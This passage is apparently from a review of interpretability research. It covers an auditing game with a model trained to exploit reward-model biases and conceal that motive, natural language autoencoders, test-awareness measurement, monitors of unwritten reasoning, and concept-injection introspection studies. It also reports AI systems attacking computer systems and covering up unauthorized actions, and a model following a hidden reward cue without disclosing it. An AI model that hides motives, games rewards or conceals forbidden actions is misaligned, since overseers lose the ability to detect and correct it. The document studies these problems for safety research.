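Here m is the difference between the logits of two answers, one correct for the original prompt and the other for the altered prompt. N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If m is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for the ablated model, f is 0.75.

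A method could raise this score simply by proposing larger circuits. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot the results as a curve. They report two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

In both, k is the proportion of connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. The measures differ because some components work against the correct answer. A circuit without them can outperform the full model, for example with an f of 1.2. This raises CPR, while CMD counts it as an error of 0.2. CPR suits researchers who want to know what supports a behaviour, and CMD suits those who want the model's whole algorithm.

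Half the range of k consists of circuits with at least half of the model's connections, so both measures depend heavily on circuits that few people would want to read. To compare methods against a known answer, Mueller and colleagues trained another model to contain a particular circuit for the name task. For this model, they could calculate an AUROC for how well a method separates the circuit's connections from the rest.

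In the other track, methods have to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers replace the stored value with one from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

The best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which estimates each component's effect on the output, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while SAE latents did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field.

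The SAE result resembles the one in which linear probes outperformed SAEs. Distributed alignment search is trained on interventions like those in the test, while an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations. The score also can't rule out the problem Makelov and colleagues found, where patching a direction has the expected effect even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition based on the benchmark, describes how researchers soon improved on these results by combining several circuit-finding methods and discarding components whose contributions were unstable. Methods for locating variables did substantially better when they used non-linear functions. Non-linear methods are more flexible, so they need control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's.

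### A model with a hidden motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden motive for use in an auditing game. The model does whatever it believes will be rated highly by reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic planted the motive in two stages. It first pretrained the model on text that included documents about a made-up University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

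Investigators don't win by noticing the chocolate. They have to discover that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit errors in reward models.

Even when investigators find the hidden property, their success doesn't show which tool was responsible. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, AI agents acted as investigators. They could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but they failed with an SAE whose training text left out the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating data. A contest between a few human teams can't isolate the effect of a tool, because the teams also differ in skill. With agents, researchers can repeat the investigation many times and change one tool at a time.

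### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such agents to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a written explanation. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the text and has to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

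‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both models start as copies of the one under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. The researchers insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in the place where the numbers for an ordinary token would go. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

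The training score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs scored 0.6–0.8.

The verbalizer could earn this reward without writing anything true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, and first trained both models on these summaries. That brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4 before reinforcement learning began. They acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases, and their style persisted through later training.

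The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Results of the auditing game

The investigators were agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a competing sparse autoencoder (SAE) on generic text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of runs without seeing the target's training data. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3% of runs, even when they had other interpretability tools.

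In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then applied the NLA to the reply. The NLA's explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the separate preferences. NLAs helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, but did not significantly increase the number of such behaviours that agents found.

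NLAs still helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining text, because those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

Some of the researchers' choices may have made the NLA look better than it would in a real audit. They trained it at a layer where an earlier study had found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer included individual preferences but no mention of reward models. The SAE used the same layer as the main NLA, so the comparison was fair in this respect, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the previous rules had undervalued.

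A more basic problem is that the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information about the Oxford study. When an explanation names the study, the name may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result as NLA training drawing out the target's latent knowledge. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not trained on the documents, could help separate the two sources. If the verbalizer still named the study, the name would not be evidence about the activations. This problem affects the claim that the activations contain the information (strength 1), but it doesn't undermine the claim of strength 5, because an auditor may not mind where the clue comes from.

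### Checks on individual explanations

Outside the game, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Nobody had planted a hidden property in that model, so the researchers looked for separate evidence in each case.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For example, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such data. This is strong confirmation because the faulty examples existed whether or not the NLA was right.

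The team also repeated the rhyme experiment. At the end of the first line, the explanations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering along the difference between the two results made Opus 4.6 use "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme about half the time. However, a vector built from text about a mouse might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse".

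In another experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. Because the edit didn't name the new answer, this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

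It is harder to check whether a model privately recognises a test. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark as tests, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measured rate never rose when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, although several of the drops were within the noise. The rate also moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from test awareness.

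These results agree with each other, but each has another possible explanation. Rewriting a prompt removes features of the benchmark that the verbalizer could recognise whether or not the model associates them with testing. Steering adds a direction related to testing, which the verbalizer may just report. The percentages also depend on the choice of 50 tokens. In a blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model's output openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

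### Explanations that are plausible but false

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation for the poem quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. To study these errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare claims in the explanations with the original text. Claims about a general theme were right more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage didn't mention.

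The training method helps explain why such errors persist. An explanation that names the wrong source but the right subject can still help the reconstructor approximate the activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most on average, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

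The verbalizer's claims were more likely to be true when they recurred at several nearby tokens, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes. They tested this rule only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. A false claim about the model's reasoning might recur just as consistently if the verbalizer keeps making the same wrong inference. A linear probe or SAE applies a simple operation to the activation, but the verbalizer is a language model and can add information that the activation doesn't contain.

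Researchers can limit the risk by using an NLA to form hypotheses and then testing them with other methods. In one case, a tool gave 492 as the answer to a sum and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem.

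### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

These tools are part of a wider move at Anthropic from full mechanistic accounts to near-term safety work. Lindsey gives several reasons for the move in the December update on the interpretability team's priorities. One is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only its written reasoning could miss more. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

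Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Planted and natural properties

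Results on planted properties carry over to ordinary models only if natural properties are about as easy to find. Compiled networks are probably easier to interpret than trained ones, because Tracr keeps their variables separate. The model in the auditing game was easier to investigate because its training documents described its motive in words, which gave the verbalizer a phrase for it. A motive that developed gradually in ordinary training might have no name, and an NLA might then report only separate habits, as it did at the later layer.

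Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information might be impossible to put into words. For example, an NLA could miss a hidden trigger that a model responds to but cannot describe, even though other methods could detect it. Anthropic calls the auditing game a "toy model of misalignment" and says it interprets the results cautiously.

Planting a property can also make it harder to find. Anthropic trained the target model to conceal its motive, whereas a model that develops an unwanted behavior by accident may not conceal it. The 12–15% success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for properties that arise by accident.

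The language-switching fault allows a more direct comparison, because it arose by accident and the researchers later found its likely cause. But one success doesn't show how often such hypotheses are wrong. Anthropic's researchers could help measure this in their investigations of real misbehaviour by recording each NLA-based hypothesis before searching for the cause, then publishing the failures along with the successes.

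## Who checks a claim, and with what access

When researchers plant a motive in a model, they know the right answer in advance. For a claim about an ordinary model, the nearest substitute is to have other people try to prove it wrong. Their options depend on where the claim appears and whether they can read and change the model's activations.

### What each kind of review catches

Anthropic publishes its interpretability research mainly on its own website, so its staff decide when a study is ready. Outsiders sometimes comment or repeat part of the work. Neel Nanda replicated part of *Towards Monosemanticity* on a different model, and Dehaene and Naccache's questions changed the workspace study while it was in progress. Expert commenters can spot weak reasoning and missing comparisons, but without access to Claude's activations they have to trust the measurements.

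Anthropic also posts short updates, which it still asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. In one from June 2026, participants in its Fellows programme averaged a model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training an SAE. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, picked the resulting latents over ordinary ones as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. The new latents were less useful for identifying the turn from a set of ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary latents). The post is brief, but the team used an open Qwen model and an existing collection of chats, so a sceptical reader can repeat the work.

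Google DeepMind's team publishes peer-reviewed work and also posts results that it considers unsuited to a paper. One such post reported that SAEs performed worse than a linear probe, and Sam Marks of Anthropic questioned the test in the discussion. Public comments can expose a faulty inference quickly, but nobody has to make or answer them. The team's open SAEs allow a more thorough check, and *AxBench* used them to test steering and detection on 500 concepts per layer. Outsiders can't check the team's Gemini probes this way because Gemini is closed.

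Conference reviewers read a paper before it is published and can demand missing controls. They seldom rerun the experiments, and they may not notice that a paper contradicts another. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

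### Two communities studying the same models

Reviewers can only check work that is submitted to them. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability developed separately from an older community that studied language models. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish the analysis of circuits in image networks from saliency maps. When this research moved to language models in 2021, others had been publishing on similar questions since about 2016 and had held a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

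Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would help advance dangerous AI capabilities. Many researchers in the older community didn't know the newer one existed.

Once the newcomers began publishing at conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing its methods. Belinkov criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of work on its topic. A popular 2022 guide by Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

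Misplaced credit doesn't make a finding false, but a group that doesn't know the earlier literature may leave out a control that others have learned to include. Zhang and Bowman probed an untrained network in 2018. Heap and colleagues published a comparable check of SAEs on full-sized language models in 2025, after SAEs had become popular. Bricken and colleagues had tried a small version in 2023, so SAE researchers had not overlooked the problem entirely.

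Nanda conceded part of the charge at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. The newer community had started submitting to general machine-learning conferences, but not to the specialised language-processing venues with similar aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that those venues' preprint rules had discouraged submissions, but that the rules have since changed. They also credit the newcomers with making the field popular and with using causal tests to back claims about attention heads more often than earlier work did. The separation has narrowed further since then, and in 2025 BlackboxNLP hosted the competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

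### Circuit tracing on open models

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collaboration in which researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode tried to reproduce and extend attribution graphs, one of Anthropic's methods. Anthropic had released a software library for building the graphs on open models. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions, so a bug in one program is unlikely to explain the shared results. The researchers were less independent than the software, because two of the paper's lead authors had also led the original work.

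Many of the original findings reappeared. In Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas prompt led to "Austin" through "Texas" latents, alongside the same kind of shortcut as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found latents that track where a clause ends. The model uses them for ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause. Intervening on these latents changed how the model continued the sentence.

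The joint study also compared cross-layer transcoders with transcoders that each cover one layer. On GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoders generally had better "replacement scores", even with the same number of parameters. This score measures how much of the influence on the output researchers can trace back to the prompt rather than to error terms. Training one set of transcoders to match GPT-2's predictions more closely reduced the mismatch from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Transcoders that match the model's predictions better therefore don't necessarily give a more complete graph.

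Other results did not match earlier findings. Previous research had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs for addition showed no such structure, only latents that work like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain that training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry, so the transcoder can match a model's answers prompt by prompt and still misrepresent how the model arranges its concepts. Goodfire found a similar discrepancy when it studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The latents Goodfire found responded to much narrower inputs than the components in an earlier account of the same behaviour. One latent promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

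These discrepancies limit what the successful replications establish. If transcoders distort every model in the same way, researchers who use them on a new model will reproduce the distortion along with the finding. Other researchers found the helix by studying addition with a different method.

Each graph also describes a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, error terms blocked the most important paths. The small open models also showed less interesting behaviour than Claude. An extension that traces attention had not been reproduced on open models as of August 2025, though Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026.

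### Asking Claude about an injected concept

Researchers can test a method on whatever model they have, but a claim about one closed model is harder to check. For example, Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, October 2025) reports that some Claude models can occasionally detect and name a concept that a researcher has put into their activations.

The technique, called concept injection, is a form of steering. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey would record the activation h just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average for other words:

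v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Lindsey added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations during a separate conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. The report had to come first because adding the vector tends to make a model talk about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

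With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey varied the experiment to test other explanations:

| Version of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Word vectors, original prompt | About 20% detected and named |
| No injection | 0 false alarms in 100 trials |
| Model may discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | 18% detected, in 50 trials |
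| Random vectors, at a much higher strength | 9 detections in 100 trials |
| Model asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection |

The version with a free choice of topic tests whether the model says "yes" only because that lets it talk about bread. In this version it could talk about bread without claiming a detection, yet the rate hardly changed. Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't rise, so the injection had not simply made the model more likely to agree in general.

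The 20% figure comes from the most favourable setting, and another Claude model graded the responses. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and doesn't claim to have found an internal representation of "having a thought about bread" that is distinct from the thought itself. Lindsey suggests that an anomaly-detection mechanism might explain the result.

### Re-examining the result on open models

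Outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude, so they repeated the experiment on models whose weights they could download. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, as 商傳媒 reports in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026). Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 20%, which also required the model to name the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that naming the concept depends on a different mechanism from detecting the injection. A model may name the concept correctly only because the injection makes it likely to mention that concept in answer to any question.

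Models that notice a change to their activations may not be detecting that the change is internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, which suggests that they detect only that something is odd. The researchers also re-examined an experiment in which models predict labels based on their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the models' success didn't show that they had special access to themselves.

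Another of Lindsey's experiments partly answers the objection about input. Opus 4.1 could often copy out a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated word that Lindsey had injected as it read the sentence, so the injection hadn't simply made it misread the text. But Lindsey's prompts specified whether to report the sentence or the "thought", so the model never had to work out where an anomaly came from.

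*Introspection or entropy?* examines whether injection distorts the output in general. It replicates Anthropic's results on open models and compares the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for distinguishing introspection from reports that merely correlate with an internal state.

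A model's denial can be misleading too. In *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied detecting anything, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. The mutual information between the injected concept and the one the researchers recovered also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The signal therefore carried some information about the concept, unlike general noise, but not enough to identify it reliably.

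In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller reviewed this work, re-ran existing experiments on a wide range of models, and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller also examined how models' accurate answers relate to their tendency to deny having mental states because they are AIs. Shiller describes the overall results as "fairly messy" but thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it.

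Shiller doesn't consider it settled whether models introspect, because only their developers can directly test the most plausible candidates. Results on open models can't refute the claim about Opus 4.1, especially since Lindsey found that post-training strongly affects a model's performance. But if an open model can produce the same answers without introspection, the answers alone are not enough evidence that Claude introspects. Shiller therefore thinks researchers with special access need to show that their models are different. Anthropic could, for example, test Claude using Singh and colleagues' comparison between altered inputs and altered activations.

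Part of the dispute is about the word "introspection". *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, ICML 2026) counts a process as introspection only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey's study had already favoured a definition of this kind over looser ones. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree on more of the standard than their conclusions suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement is empirical.

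### A proposal for continuous auditing

The introspection results are spread across a company website, conference papers, forum posts and news reports. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could collect and discuss such material, including failed replications and corrections too small for a paper. Researchers could keep reviewing work after publication, in addition to ordinary peer review. They gain little prestige from checking other people's work, so the platform would keep a public record of each person's contributions.

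Lan and colleagues hope these discussions will produce shared guidelines. Their early examples include running a method on randomised models, testing it on random examples as well as chosen ones, and following a successful probe with an intervention. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour. They cite as a precedent the minimum reporting requirements that biologists drew up in 2001 for microarrays, a tool for measuring gene activity.

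The platform would also record what each claim depends on, including the kinds of assumptions that Lin and Liu want authors to disclose. If one of these turned out to be false, the platform would warn anyone following the claim. For the introspection study, the record might list the vectors' meanings, the grading by another Claude model, and the assumption that a report of an injected thought reflects something internal. Singh and colleagues' result would cast doubt on that assumption without changing the measured detection rate. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these dependencies and rerun code, with people checking their work.

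Someone who shares Google DeepMind's priorities might reply that a method is established if it works in practice. Lan and colleagues answer that researchers still have to define "works" and check whether their benchmark resembles real use. The platform in the proposal has no community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues don't settle who would govern the guidelines or how anyone could afford exhaustive tests on the largest models.

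A lab with closed weights could meet many of these requirements. It could publish its prompts, grading rules, responses and failed experiments, run the recommended controls, and answer objections. It could also release its tools for use on other models. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the training code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models. Outsiders can use these to check how well the method works, but not whether it correctly described Claude Opus 4.6.

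Rerunning an experiment on the closed model itself is harder, because an auditor needs access to its activations. A lab could run tests that outsiders designed and fixed in advance, though readers would still have to trust its account of the results. The lab could instead let auditors inject vectors and record activations through a restricted service, without giving them the weights. For the introspection study, auditors could measure the detection rate themselves and try controls that Anthropic had not thought of.
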